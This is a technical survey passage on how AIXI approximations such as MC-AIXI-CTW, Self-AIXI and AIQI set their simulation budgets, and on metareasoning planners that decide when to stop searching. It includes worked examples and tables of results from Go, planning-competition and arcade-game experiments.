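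Covering the full 299 cycles of the effective horizon with the same computation would leave 12 simulations per action, and nearly all the moves in them would be random. For power discounting, Lamont and colleagues instead shortened the horizon from 10 to 7 when they raised κ from 10,000 to 100,000. They thought 7 was the shortest horizon that could still reveal the large reward. They could make this choice because they knew the length of the chain, just as Veness and colleagues knew the rules of the problems when they picked horizons by hand. An agent that still has to learn its environment can't tell from its simulations whether a larger reward lies one cycle beyond the horizon.

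## Later AIXI approximations and their planning budgets

Designers of later agents have tried to make them choose well with fewer simulations than MC-AIXI-CTW needs. Some simplify the environment model so that the agent can reuse simulation results across cycles. Others let the agent learn the value of its actions from experience, with little or no search.

### States built from yes-or-no questions

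MC-AIXI-CTW predicts each percept from the most recent bits of history, which works better for small puzzles than for problems with large observations. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) introduced Φ-AIXI-CTW, which replaces those bits with the answers to yes-or-no questions about the history, called predicates. One predicate could be whether the observed infection rate is above a certain level. The answers together form the agent's current state, and a modified version of context-tree weighting predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action.

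Their main test was an epidemic spreading through a network of 1,133 people. In each cycle the agent sees a test result for every person (positive, negative or unknown) and chooses one of 11 actions, which are to do nothing or to vaccinate or quarantine some of the people. At two bits per person, one observation takes 2,266 bits. If the planner sampled observations in this form, two simulations would almost never produce the same observation, so they could share statistics only for the first action. In one experiment, an automatic selection procedure kept 34 of 1,489 predicates, which reduced the state to 34 bits.

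Φ-AIXI-CTW still plans each action with ρUCT. Unlike MC-AIXI-CTW, it keeps the search tree's nodes and their value estimates for the agent's whole lifetime. They remain useful because the nodes represent states, which recur, whereas a node for a complete history is useless once the agent's actual history differs from it. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng write that this greatly reduces the number of simulations needed per step, but they don't give the number they used or report any test of different budgets.

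With stored values, the simulation budget no longer measures how much search supports a choice. If the agent runs 50 simulations from a state on each of 100 visits, its choice on the last visit uses results from 5,000 simulations. But the older simulations came from an earlier and probably worse model. If the agent takes plain averages, as ρUCT does, they count as much as the new ones. The paper doesn't explain whether the agent gives old simulations less weight, or how it combines estimates for the same state at different distances from the search horizon, which cover different numbers of future rewards.

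The agent matched or beat two decision-tree methods, U-Tree and PARSS-DT, on four small problems, including Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, and beat both on the epidemic. But when vaccines were highly effective, it kept vaccinating people after further doses had stopped helping. Yang-Zhao and colleagues trace this mistake to the predicates, which mostly describe the current infection rate rather than how often the agent has already vaccinated. The agent can therefore treat two situations with different vaccination records as the same state. More simulations would only make its estimate for that combined state more precise.

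### Ten models with separate searches

Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, extended this design to an agent that receives new models during its life. DynamicHedgeAIXI has up to ten models of the Φ-AIXI-CTW type, called specialists. Each specialist $i$ estimates the value $Q_i(h,a)$ of every action $a$ after history $h$, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted average:

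$$a_t=\arg\max_a\sum_i \hat w_i\,Q_i(h,a)$$

The weights $\hat w_i$ depend on how well each specialist has predicted rewards. Every 4,000 cycles in the experiments, the program replaced the lowest-weighted specialist with a new one, to imitate a human expert supplying better models over time.

The action values do not come from a learnt table. Each specialist estimates them by Monte Carlo tree search, with these settings:

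| Problem | Search horizon | Simulations per cycle | Predicates per specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 4 | 40 | 2 |
| Taxi | 14 | 50 | 17 |
| Epidemic control | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Yang-Zhao and colleagues give no reason for these budgets and did not vary them. They also don't specify whether the budget applies to each specialist or to all ten together. It probably applies to each, because sharing 20 simulations among ten specialists would give each only two for 11 actions. Even 20 is very few, because a search from an empty tree needs 12 for the initial rollout and one try of each action, which leaves eight to compare the actions. The agent may reuse values from earlier cycles, as Φ-AIXI-CTW does, but Yang-Zhao and colleagues don't mention this.

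Over five runs, DynamicHedgeAIXI did far better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT on the epidemic and on Taxi, where the agent picks up a passenger on a small grid and delivers them. In Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors it was less stable than U-Tree but eventually played optimally. Veness and colleagues used 5,000 simulations per action for near-optimal play in that game, whereas DynamicHedgeAIXI used at most 400, even if each of its ten specialists ran 40. The right two predicates describe the opponent completely, so a good specialist has only four states and three moves to evaluate. A suitable model can apparently replace a lot of search, although neither experiment established the smallest budget that would work.

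Averaging the results of separate searches has a drawback that a larger budget can't remove. Suppose the agent in the Tiger problem could also wait for zero reward, and it has two equally weighted specialist models, each of which places the gold behind a different door with probability 1. Opening either door has an average reward of −45. In each specialist's search, waiting scores one point higher than listening, because listening loses a point and provides no new information under that model. The agent would wait forever. With a horizon of three cycles, expectimax on the mixture of the two models would listen, because its calculation includes the possibility that a report could show which model is right.

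Yang-Zhao and colleagues also prove that DynamicHedgeAIXI's value estimates approach those of the best available sequence of models. Their bound on the total squared error grows with the cube of the horizon, so, all else equal, it is 43 times larger at a horizon of 14 than at 4. The bound doesn't depend on the number of simulations, because the proof assumes that every specialist calculates its values exactly.

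### Self-AIXI's one-step choice

Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It replaces the search for a good plan with a prediction of what the agent itself will do. It has two mixtures. The environment mixture ξ predicts percepts, as in AIXI, and the policy mixture ζ predicts the agent's own next action. With $m$ cycles left and no discounting, the value of an action is

$$Q^m(h,a)=\sum_x \xi(x\mid ha)\Big[r+\sum_{a'}\zeta(a'\mid hax)\,Q^{m-1}(hax,a')\Big],\qquad Q^0=0$$

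Self-AIXI maximises only once, when it picks the current action. For the next action $a'$, it averages over what it expects to do, whereas expectimax would take a maximum. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning may work in a similar way, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

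The agent improves because ζ learns from the agent's actions. When the agent finds a better action than ζ predicted, ζ becomes more likely to predict that action in similar situations, which changes the values of the actions leading up to it. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares this process to temporal-difference learning, in which an agent gradually corrects its value estimates from experience.

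The six-step chain with rewards of 5 and 100 shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the horizon is 6 and ζ gives the patient move the same probability $q$ at every later step. A patient first move is better only if $100q^5 > 5$, which requires $q$ to be above about 0.55. An agent that starts with $q=0.5$ takes the small reward, ζ learns from this choice, and $q$ falls further. Random exploration can break the cycle if ζ distinguishes between positions on the chain. One step from the end, the agent is choosing between 100 and 5, so it makes the patient move regardless of what it expects to do later. ζ learns to predict that move, which makes the patient move more attractive at the step before.

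Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour, but their proof relied on assumptions that Cole Wyeth later criticised as unjustified. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee add a small, constant rate of random exploration and prove that the agent's loss eventually stays below a limit that depends on that rate. Their proof avoids the disputed assumptions but requires the agent to include its own policy and the true environment among the possibilities it considers.

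Self-AIXI still needs a lot of computation because its exact formula sums over every sequence of actions and percepts, as expectimax does. A program could instead draw actions from ζ and percepts from ξ up to the horizon and average the rewards for each first action. This would be the flat planner of Veness and colleagues with learnt rollouts in place of random ones. Its accuracy would depend on the number of samples, so a programmer would again have to set a simulation budget, which is not part of Self-AIXI's definition.

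Self-AIXI also relies on experience for some of what ρUCT does through computation. ρUCT can find a new six-step plan within a single search and begin following it at once, whereas Self-AIXI has to take the unfamiliar actions in the real environment before ζ can assign them high probability.

Unlike MC-AIXI-CTW's model, the policy mixture ζ would also capture some effects of the agent's limited computation. If a program with a small budget often chose poor actions in certain situations, ζ would come to assign those actions higher probability there, and the values of earlier actions would reflect this. The agent still could not decide to run more samples.

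### An agent that doesn't simulate

Kim and Lee also introduce an agent called AIQI (universal AI with Q-induction), which has no environment model and runs no simulations. It learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action, in four steps:

1. Once $H$ cycles have passed since an action, the program adds up the rewards that followed and rounds the total to one of $M$ levels.
2. It writes this number into the history next to the action.
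3. A mixture of predictors learns to predict the number from the action and the history before it.
4. To choose an action, the program calculates the average predicted total for every option and picks the highest, apart from occasional random exploration.

The totals for the most recent $H-1$ actions are not yet known when the agent chooses, so Kim and Lee use $N$ mixtures in rotation, where $N$ is at least $H$. Each mixture uses the totals from only every $N$th cycle, and those are complete by the time it makes its next prediction.

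AIQI-CTW uses context-tree weighting for its predictions. In Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, it considers three moves and nine possible totals, each encoded in four bits. To choose an action, it makes at most 45 bit predictions, each along a path of about 32 nodes, for a total of about 1,400 node visits. MC-AIXI-CTW with 200 simulations makes about 102,000 node updates to choose an action.

Kim and Lee compared the two programs on three of the original test problems. They ran MC-AIXI-CTW with smaller budgets and less experience than Veness and colleagues had listed for near-optimal play, although the budget for Kuhn Poker was only a fifth lower:

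| Problem | Simulations, 2011 | Simulations, 2026 | Cycles of learning, 2011 | Cycles of learning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 5,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Kuhn Poker | 250 | 200 | 5,000,000 | 5,000 |
| 4×4 Grid | 500 | 40 | 25,000 | 5,000 |

Kim and Lee reduced the number of simulations in the 4×4 Grid and shortened all the MC-AIXI-CTW runs to keep the running time manageable. AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 cycles on each problem. They plot average reward from eight runs but don't list final scores. AIQI-CTW did better than MC-AIXI-CTW on all three problems, though they add that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

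The comparison shows that AIQI-CTW makes better use of limited computing time in these games. It doesn't show how much the low simulation budget harmed MC-AIXI-CTW, because that agent also had little time to learn. In Kuhn Poker, it had a thousandth of the experience used for the 2011 result. In Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, its exploration rate was still 95 per cent after 5,000 cycles, so nearly all its actions in the first half of the run were random. Varying the budget would have helped to separate these effects, but Kim and Lee did not do this.

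AIQI's guarantees also require much larger settings than these experiments used. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings and a mixture that includes the correct predictor, the agent's expected discounted return eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. For a discount factor of 0.99 and a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their conditions require a horizon of 917 cycles, 10,000 reward levels and about 1,300 mixtures. In Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, AIQI-CTW used a horizon of 4, nine levels and four mixtures. AIQI removes the simulation budget, but the designer must still choose how far ahead the agent looks.

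Because AIQI has no environment model, it can also misjudge actions when it learns from another player's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove this with a task in which an agent earns 1 for taking the same correct action several times in a row. Starting correctly and then making a mistake earns nothing, while starting with any other action earns a small, certain reward. Suppose that reward is 0.3 and the recorded player completes only 15 per cent of the sequences it starts correctly. AIQI learns from the record that a correct start is worth 0.15, so it prefers the 0.3. A planner that learnt the rules from the same record could work out that it should finish the sequence.

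### The budget in open-source code

In *infotheory 1.1.1*, the `num_simulations` setting controls the search budget. It has no default in the agent's configuration, so the programmer must supply a value, and any number from 1 up is accepted. The program passes this number to the planner unchanged each time the agent plans. The agent's actions cannot alter the setting, and the agent's public interface has no function for changing it, so using a different budget requires creating a new agent.

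The planner also runs the same number of simulations whichever environment model the programmer picks. The library offers context trees as well as neural networks such as RWKV and Mamba, which take far more computation for each simulated bit. Switching from a context tree to a neural network can therefore make every decision much slower.

The planning code in *infotheory 1.1.1* has a flaw that appears at very small budgets. With a budget of 1, the agent takes action 0 in every planned cycle, because each search starts from an empty tree and the initial rollout records no statistics for comparing actions. The same happens whenever the budget is no larger than the number of processor threads, because each thread gets its own copy of the empty tree and runs a single simulation. Kim and Lee's budget of 40 simulations in the 4×4 Grid would have this result on a computer with 64 threads.

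In the release announcement *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, Noah (2026) reports that the library's MC-AIXI-CTW runs 70 to 140 times as fast as *pyaixi* and 1.4 to 3 times as fast as a C++ version. The three programs earned similar rewards. In 18 trials, the new program scored below both of the others six times, between them seven times and above both five times. If the three were equally good, we would expect each outcome about six times.

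Kim and Lee used the *pyaixi* implementation of MC-AIXI-CTW, so their budgets partly reflect its speed. An implementation 70 times faster could run 2,800 simulations in the time *pyaixi* takes to run 40. In 2011, 500 simulations gave near-optimal play on the 4×4 Grid.

AIQI-CTW also benefits from faster code. Noah found that the library's AIQI-CTW is 5 to 10 times as fast as its MC-AIXI-CTW. The announcement doesn't give the number of simulations used in that comparison. AIQI-CTW has no simulation budget, so doubling MC-AIXI-CTW's budget would nearly double the speed ratio.

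## Planners that decide how long to search

MC-AIXI-CTW runs the same number of simulations for easy and hard choices. In the Tiger problem, opening a door is worth 44 points less than listening when the agent has heard no reports, but only 5.5 points less after one report. Because the second gap is one eighth the size, a planner needs about 64 times as many equally noisy simulations to tell the two actions apart with the same reliability. Veness and colleagues' agent ran 25,000 simulations for both choices, but if the choice after one report needs that many, about 400 would be enough before any report.

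Other tree-search planners stop when more search no longer seems worthwhile, or when an external time limit expires. None of the planners below is an AIXI approximation, and most plan with the true rules of their problem instead of a learnt model.

### The value of one more simulation

A simulation earns no reward itself. It can help only by changing the action that the planner finally takes. Let $\mu_a$ be the expected reward of action $a$ given the simulations so far, $\mu'_a$ the same estimate after one more simulation, and $c$ the cost of running it. The simulation is then worth

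$$\mathbb E\big[\max_a\mu'_a\big]-\max_a\mu_a-c$$

This is the value of computation, in the simple version that looks only one simulation ahead.

The following example uses a model from *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the planner initially treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ simulations of B, its expected reward is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the planner's reward.

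Initially, both actions have an expected reward of 0.5. The first simulation of B succeeds half the time, and a success raises B's expected reward to 0.667. If the simulation fails, B drops to 0.333 and the planner takes A. The expected reward after the simulation is therefore $\tfrac12\times0.667+\tfrac12\times0.5=0.583$, a gain of 0.083 before subtracting the 0.01 penalty for simulating.

Suppose the first simulation succeeds. One failure would only bring B back to 0.5, level with A, so no single result can make A the better choice. The formula gives −0.01, so a planner that uses it stops. But it would do better to simulate B again and, if that fails, once more. Both simulations fail with probability 1/6, in which case B drops to 0.4 and switching to A gains 0.1. The average gain is 0.017 and the average cost is only 0.013, because the planner runs the second simulation only a third of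 the time.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step formula favours another simulation, the best stopping rule also continues. The formula therefore errs only by stopping too soon, which it often does. They also prove that in a choice like this one, the best rule never runs more than $0.25/c-3$ simulations, where $c$ is the cost of each simulation. That limit is 22 at a cost of 0.01, and it reaches 500 only if the cost is below about 0.0005.

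Some problems have no limit on how many simulations can be worth running. If B's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, a success and a failure cancel out exactly, so the evidence can return to even any number of times. If simulations take little enough compute, it is worth continuing each time.

Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, distinguishes three aims a planner can have: to make the best decision within a fixed budget, to weigh the quality of its decision against a penalty for computation, or to search until it can prove its answer optimal. Only the second and third give it a reason to stop early. Before any penalty, the expected gain from another simulation is never negative, because the planner can always ignore the result. MC-AIXI-CTW has a fixed budget and no penalty for computation, so running every simulation is reasonable given its aim.

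### Stopping early in Go

Hay and colleagues tested a stopping rule in the Go program Pachi on a 9×9 board. At the current position, their version used an upper bound on the value of information to choose which move to simulate, and stopped when that bound fell below a threshold. Deeper in the tree, it used ordinary UCT. It carried unused simulations over to the next move. With a nominal budget of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 per cent of its games against Pachi's UCT version.

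The stopping rule doesn't explain this result by itself. The new version also distributed its simulations differently, and its opponent had a simpler stopping rule and could also save unused simulations. Early stopping helped most at intermediate budgets. With too few simulations it led to poor moves, and with very many the saved simulations did little to improve the next move.

MC-AIXI-CTW can reuse part of its search tree, but it cannot save effort on an easy choice and spend it on a hard one.

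### From grid worlds to the Prost planner

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015), the agent spends each step either taking the action its planner currently recommends or planning further, and both have a cost. The planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action, and the bound falls as planning continues. Lin's rule for choosing between planning and acting assumes that the next round of planning will lower each bound by a random fraction of its last drop, and that this fraction is the same for every action.

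Suppose action A has a bound of 10, which the last round left unchanged, and action B has a bound of 11 after a drop of 4. If the next round repeats more than a quarter of that drop, B's bound falls below A's. Averaged over all fractions from 0 to 1, the lower of the two bounds is 8.875, so another round should reduce it by 1.125 from the current 10. The agent plans again if the penalty for a round is 1, and acts if it is 2.

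Lin tested the rule on a 100×100 grid with winds that push the agent. One baseline planned only at the start, for a set number of rounds. Another planned with a set probability at every step. When the agent stayed in place while planning, Lin's rule beat both baselines at every planning penalty tested, even when they used their best settings. The rule did badly on a grid where the wind carried the agent away from the goal during planning. The agent would drift into an unfamiliar cell, where it had no record of earlier drops and had to plan again, and the wind would carry it further. On that grid, planning for one to three rounds at the start was close to optimal.

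Badenberg (2017), in *Metareasoning for Deliberation Time Distribution in the PROST Planner*, adapted Lin's rule to Prost, which uses UCT and is therefore closer to MC-AIXI-CTW. Prost has a fixed total time for a series of runs and normally divides what is left equally among the remaining steps. Badenberg compared the rules on 12 types of problem from two planning competitions, with relative scores from 0 to 100:

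| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Equal share of the remaining time | 86 |
| Lin's rule, adapted to UCT | 56 |
| The same, after at least 0.1 seconds of planning | 70 |
| With the minimum and a penalty for planning when time is short | 72 |
| With the minimum, the penalty and a bonus for planning when time is plentiful | 83 |

The adapted rule stopped too early because, like the one-step formula in the example, it ignored changes in the preferred action that take several rounds. UCT made this worse because its estimates can rise as well as fall, so a small last change does little to predict the next one. Stopping early also helped only if a later step used the saved time. The biggest improvements came from forcing the planner to search longer, which suggests that the rule was poor at predicting when search would help. The rule did have some successes, such as on the wildfire problems,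 where the plain version scored 90 against 60 for equal shares.

In a separate comparison, simple hand-made rules that ignored the search results did about as well as equal shares. Three rules that gave more time to early steps scored 84 to 86, a fourth scored 82, and equal shares scored 83. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Badenberg tuned two of the rules on the same problems. Still, nothing here suggests that adding Lin's rule to MC-AIXI-CTW would beat a sensible fixed budget.

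### Dividing a fixed amount of time

A longer search also leaves less time for learning. In 2020, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues, in *Think Neither Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, measured this trade-off in a program modelled on AlphaZero, which combines tree search with a neural network. The search results train the network, and the network guides later searches, so longer searches give better training examples but fewer of them. Moerland and colleagues fixed the total computing time for three control tasks and varied the number of simulations before each real step:

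| Task | Total time | Best number of simulations per step |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 seconds | 8 |
| MountainCar (rocking a car up a hill) | 150 minutes | 32 |
| RaceCar (steering towards a ball) | 270 minutes | 32 |

In RaceCar, the program completed 750 episodes with 16 simulations per step, 332 with 32, and 93 with 128. It settled on a worse policy too soon with 16 simulations and had too few examples to learn from with 128. Each result is an average of only three runs, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but an intermediate budget did best on all three tasks.

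Veness and colleagues also gave their Tiger agent a much smaller budget for learning than for evaluation. But they measured learning in cycles of experience, so their results don't show which learning budget would be best for a given number of hours.

### Playing against a clock

The General Video Game AI Competition gives programs 40 milliseconds per move, much like the 100 milliseconds in the AIXIjs comparison with Thompson sampling. Nelson's 2016 paper *Investigating Vanilla MCTS Scaling on the GVG-AI Game Corpus* tested whether more time would make the competition easy for its baseline program, a standard Monte Carlo tree search that ran about 30 simulations in 40 milliseconds. Like Aslanides, Nelson limited simulations instead of time so that the results wouldn't depend on the computer, then tried 1 to 1,024 simulations per move on 62 arcade-style games.

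The program's win rate rose from about 22 per cent at the competition's limit to 26 per cent at around 256 simulations, then levelled off. In more than half of the games, it rarely won at any budget. Extra search mostly changed how it lost. At the largest budgets, it avoided explicit defeats, such as running into an enemy, in 78 per cent of games, but it often survived until the time limit without reaching the goal. Each rollout covered only 10 moves, so the program may have missed longer winning plans. A stopping rule that only controlled the number of simulations would not have fixed this, nor would it fix MC-AIXI-CTW's short search horizon.

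In real-time problems, the situation also changes while the agent searches. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, studied games that continue during the search. In their versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the planner can run 32 simulations per frame. Before each search, a small neural network called a gate uses the current state of the game to set the search length, from one to four frames. During a longer search, the agent acts on the planner's initial estimates, and the search accounts for those moves. In two board games, Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board stays the same during the search but the player's clock runs down.

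The gate learns from the game's own rewards, so nobody has to specify a separate penalty for search time. If a long search lets a ghost catch the agent, the lost reward is the penalty. Muppidi and colleagues found that the gate beat every fixed budget in all five games and still worked when the game and the agent ran on separate processors. In the three arcade games, all the budgets allowed an average of 32 simulations per frame, so the advantage came from when the agent searched, not from more computation. MC-AIXI-CTW has no comparable mechanism. Its Pacman ghosts stand still during a search, so its rewards contain no information about the harm caused by delay.

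### Stopping when confident

A planner can also stop when further search is unlikely to change its move. Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Stop*, found that on a full-size Go board, an AlphaZero-style program often gained nothing from a long search. Out of a maximum of 6,400 simulations, it needed 692 on average to settle on a good enough move, and in over 62 per cent of positions it needed only one. They trained extra neural networks to predict whether more simulations would change the move, and stopped the search when a change seemed unlikely. In the board game NoGo, this made the program 2.5 times as fast with a similar win rate.

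MC-AIXI-CTW probably couldn't save as much, because its first simulation in an empty ρUCT tree is a random rollout, while the Go program's first simulation uses a network trained on many games.

Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a stopping rule with a mathematical guarantee instead of a learnt prediction. Their algorithm decides whether the value of a position is at least θ. It takes random samples at the leaves of a fixed tree and, after each one, calculates how strongly the data support the current answer over the opposite one. It stops when this measure is high enough to keep the probability of a wrong answer below a chosen limit δ. A modified version looks for an action worth at least θ, or reports that there is none.

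As δ approaches zero, the expected number of samples grows in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)$, and Nameki and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same guarantee can do better in this limit. In one of their examples, with six endpoints, the theoretical minimum is about 5,000 samples for δ = $10^{-10}$, and squaring δ to $10^{-20}$ would double that minimum. In tests on trees with 9 to 243 endpoints, the algorithm made no errors in 1,000 runs at each setting.

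The guarantee does not cover whether certainty is worth the computation. When a position's value is very close to θ, halving the gap between them means the planner needs about four times as many samples, even though a wrong answer matters less. The value of computation handles this case better because it includes how much the agent could lose.

The guarantee also depends on a tree that doesn't grow and on samples whose averages don't change over time. The tree's nodes take maxima and minima, as in a two-player game, whereas ρUCT also has to average over percepts. Even without those differences, the algorithm would measure confidence in its own tree's values, so if those values were misleading, as the flat planner's were in Extended Tiger, it would assign high confidence to a mistake.

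Running fewer simulations doesn't always make training faster. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program that keeps playing games against itself while its network learns from earlier ones. Here, less search shortens training only if the network would otherwise have to wait for new games. Braun raised the number of simulations per move in stages from 300 to 800 as training progressed.

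### What the programmer still chooses

All of these methods leave some settings to the programmer:

| Method | What ends a search | Chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | The estimated value of a simulation is too low | The threshold ($10^{-6}$, from trial games) and the nominal budget |
| Lin | Acting looks better than more planning | The costs of planning and acting |
| Badenberg | Lin's rule with adjustments | The total time, the minimum time and the penalty |
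| Moerland and colleagues | A fixed count | The total time and the count |
| Muppidi and colleagues | The gate's choice of budget | The list of budgets |
| Lan and colleagues | A change of move looks unlikely | The maximum budget and the thresholds |
| Nameki and colleagues | The error probability is low enough | θ and δ |

The value of time is the hardest of these to choose for an agent like MC-AIXI-CTW. In the Cheese Maze, a simulation takes about a millisecond and the cheese is worth 10 points, but nothing in the maze determines how many points a millisecond is worth. The programmer would have to make up that number, and a poor choice could do as much harm as a poor simulation budget.

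Deciding when to stop searching also takes computation. Lin proves that finding the best division between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem. But finding that division still takes more work than the planning it is supposed to save, and the agent would then have to decide how long to spend on that calculation, and so on. Practical methods avoid this regress by using approximations that need little computation. Lin's rule takes time proportional to the number of actions, and Muppidi and colleagues' gate needs one pass through a small network.

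A simple check on whether to keep searching would add almost no computation to MC-AIXI-CTW. One simulation in the Cheese Maze requires 6,912 updates to the context trees, while comparing the average rewards of four moves takes only a few operations.

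## Where the budget stands in the theory

MC-AIXI-CTW could easily afford a check on whether to keep searching, but AIXI's theory gives no reason to include one, because it never counts computation as a cost. The agents in the AIXI family differ in how they limit their planning, but all of them inherit this feature:

| Agent | Who sets the budget | Unit | Does the environment wait? | Can the agent represent the budget? |
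|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW | The programmer, separately for learning and evaluation | Simulations per action | Yes | No |
| AIXIjs | The programmer or the person using the web page | Simulations per action (milliseconds in one comparison) | Yes | No |
| Monte Carlo AIμ | The experimenters | Simulations per action | Yes | No |
| DynamicHedgeAIXI | The programmer | Simulations per cycle | Yes | No |
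| AIQI-CTW | Nobody, because it runs no simulations | None | Yes | It has none |
| Planner with a gate (Muppidi and colleagues) | A trained network, from a list of budgets | Frames | Not in the arcade games | Yes, the network chooses it |

The last two columns are connected. If the environment waits while the agent searches, a longer search does not by itself change what the agent observes, so the agent's model cannot learn about the budget from its observations.

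### An environment without a clock

Veness and colleagues define an environment as a sequence of functions, one for each number of cycles $n$:

$$\rho_n:\mathcal A^n\to \text{Density}(\mathcal X^n)$$

Each environment function takes a list of $n$ actions and returns a probability distribution over lists of $n$ percepts. Two agents that send the same actions face the same distribution, however long each takes to choose them. The definition's "chronological condition" only prevents an action from changing the probabilities of earlier percepts, so it constrains the order of events but not how long they take.

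For delay to matter, the functions would need a second input, such as the number of seconds $\tau_k$ the agent spent on each action $a_k$. Pacman's ghosts could then move further after a longer search. The definition has no such input, so none of the theorems about these environments depends on how long the agent takes to act.

### What the convergence theorems cover

The main theorem about ρUCT concerns an unlimited number of simulations. For every history $h$ and every margin $\varepsilon>0$,

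$$\lim_{T(h)\to\infty}\Pr\big(|V^m(h)-\hat V^m(h)|\le\varepsilon\big)=1$$

where $V^m(h)$ is the exact expectimax value under the model that the planner samples from, $\hat V^m(h)$ is ρUCT's estimate, and $T(h)$ is the number of visits to the node. The result comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári's work on UCT and requires a suitable exploration constant $C$. The probability of choosing a worse action also goes to zero.

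A limit of this kind doesn't restrict what happens after 500 simulations. A planner that ignored its first million simulations and then started ρUCT would satisfy the same theorem. In the Cheese Maze, four moves and 512 possible percept codes give 2,048 decision nodes one cycle ahead, so a 500-simulation search from an empty tree can't visit them all. The agent still plays well because the learnt model gives nearly all the probability to a few percepts, which the theorem doesn't rely on.

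A second result, Theorem 2 in Veness and colleagues' paper, bounds the errors of the learnt model. It covers environments that a fixed set of suffix trees can describe exactly, with one tree for each of the $k$ percept bits. For any policy π (a rule that assigns an action to every history), it compares the policy's expected reward under the model, $v_\Upsilon$, with its expected reward in the true environment, $v_\mu$. Over a life of $b$ cycles with a horizon of at most $H$,

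$$\sum_{t=1}^{b}\mathbb E\big[(v_\Upsilon-v_\mu)^2\big]\le 2H^3r_{\max}^2\Big[\sum_{i=1}^k\Gamma_i+\sum_{j=1}^k L_j\,\gamma(b/L_j)\Big]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\Gamma_i$ is the number of bits needed to describe the $i$-th tree, $L_j$ is the number of leaves of the $j$-th tree, and $\gamma(z)=\tfrac12\log z+1$ for $z\ge1$.

Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors has four percept bits, a horizon of 4 and, after rewards are shifted to avoid negative numbers, a largest reward of 2. Suppose each of its four trees has 20 leaves and takes 39 bits to describe. With logarithms to base 2, the bound after 10,000 cycles allows a root-mean-square error of 5.5 points in a four-cycle total that ranges from 0 to 8. After a million cycles, it allows 0.66. The model therefore improves with experience, though the bound is too loose to explain good play after 10,000 cycles. The bound doesn't depend on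 the number of simulations, because both values in it are exact rather than estimated by search.

Theorem 3 concerns the agent's choices in environments whose rules never change, whose percepts depend only on the last $n$ cycles, and in which no mistake is permanent. At each cycle, an agent with a lifespan of $b$ cycles plans over all its remaining cycles, using a mixture of countably many such environments. As $b$ grows, its average reward approaches the best possible in every environment in the mixture, a property called self-optimising.

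Veness and colleagues combine this theorem with the convergence of ρUCT to argue that MC-AIXI-CTW is self-optimising too. They add that the argument isn't completely rigorous, because their context trees have continuous parameters and so contain uncountably many models. The actual programs are also far from meeting the theorem's planning conditions, because they use short horizons and fixed budgets.

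### Search errors and model errors

The loss from a bad action can come from the search or from the model. Let $Q_\mu(a)$ be the exact value of action $a$ in the true environment and $Q_\xi(a)$ its exact value under the learnt model. If the best action is $a^*$ and the agent takes $a$, its loss is

$$Q_\mu(a^*)-Q_\mu(a)=\underbrace{[Q_\mu(a^*)-Q_\xi(a^*)]+[Q_\xi(a)-Q_\mu(a)]}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{[Q_\xi(a^*)-Q_\xi(a)]}_{\text{search}}$$

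More simulations affect only the last bracket. A perfect search picks the action with the highest value under the model, which makes that bracket zero or negative.

Suppose a sign shows the agent which of Tiger's two doors is safe, but the agent must then walk for ten cycles to reach them. At the doors, it can also leave for a reward of zero. Each cycle takes 11 bits, so a context depth of 96 covers fewer than nine cycles and no longer includes the sign when the agent chooses. After learning from random choices, the model estimates the value of each door at −45, so the agent leaves, although it could earn 10 by following the sign. Its loss of 10 is the sum of a model error of 55 and a search term of −45. More simulations would only make the estimate of −45 more precise.

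Veness and colleagues list this restricted set of models as one of the two main limitations of their agent. They expect poor performance wherever suffix trees of limited depth predict badly, and consider it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. A faster computer would allow deeper contexts and more simulations, but the mixture would still contain only suffix trees, a tiny part of the programs in AIXI's mixture.

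The two errors can also make each other worse. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that AIXI learns to correctly predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. If a short search wrongly rejects an action, the agent also misses the experience that would have improved its model of that action. Random exploration reduces this problem in MC-AIXI-CTW.

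### Reward per cycle and reward per second

In Tiger, the comparison between simulation budgets can depend heavily on whether reward is measured per cycle or per second. With 25,000 simulations per action, MC-AIXI-CTW averaged 1.12 points per cycle and took 10.6 seconds per action, so it earned about 0.106 points per second. With 500 simulations, an action would take about 0.21 seconds. The agent would then earn more per second if it averaged more than 0.022 points per cycle, a fiftieth of its original score.

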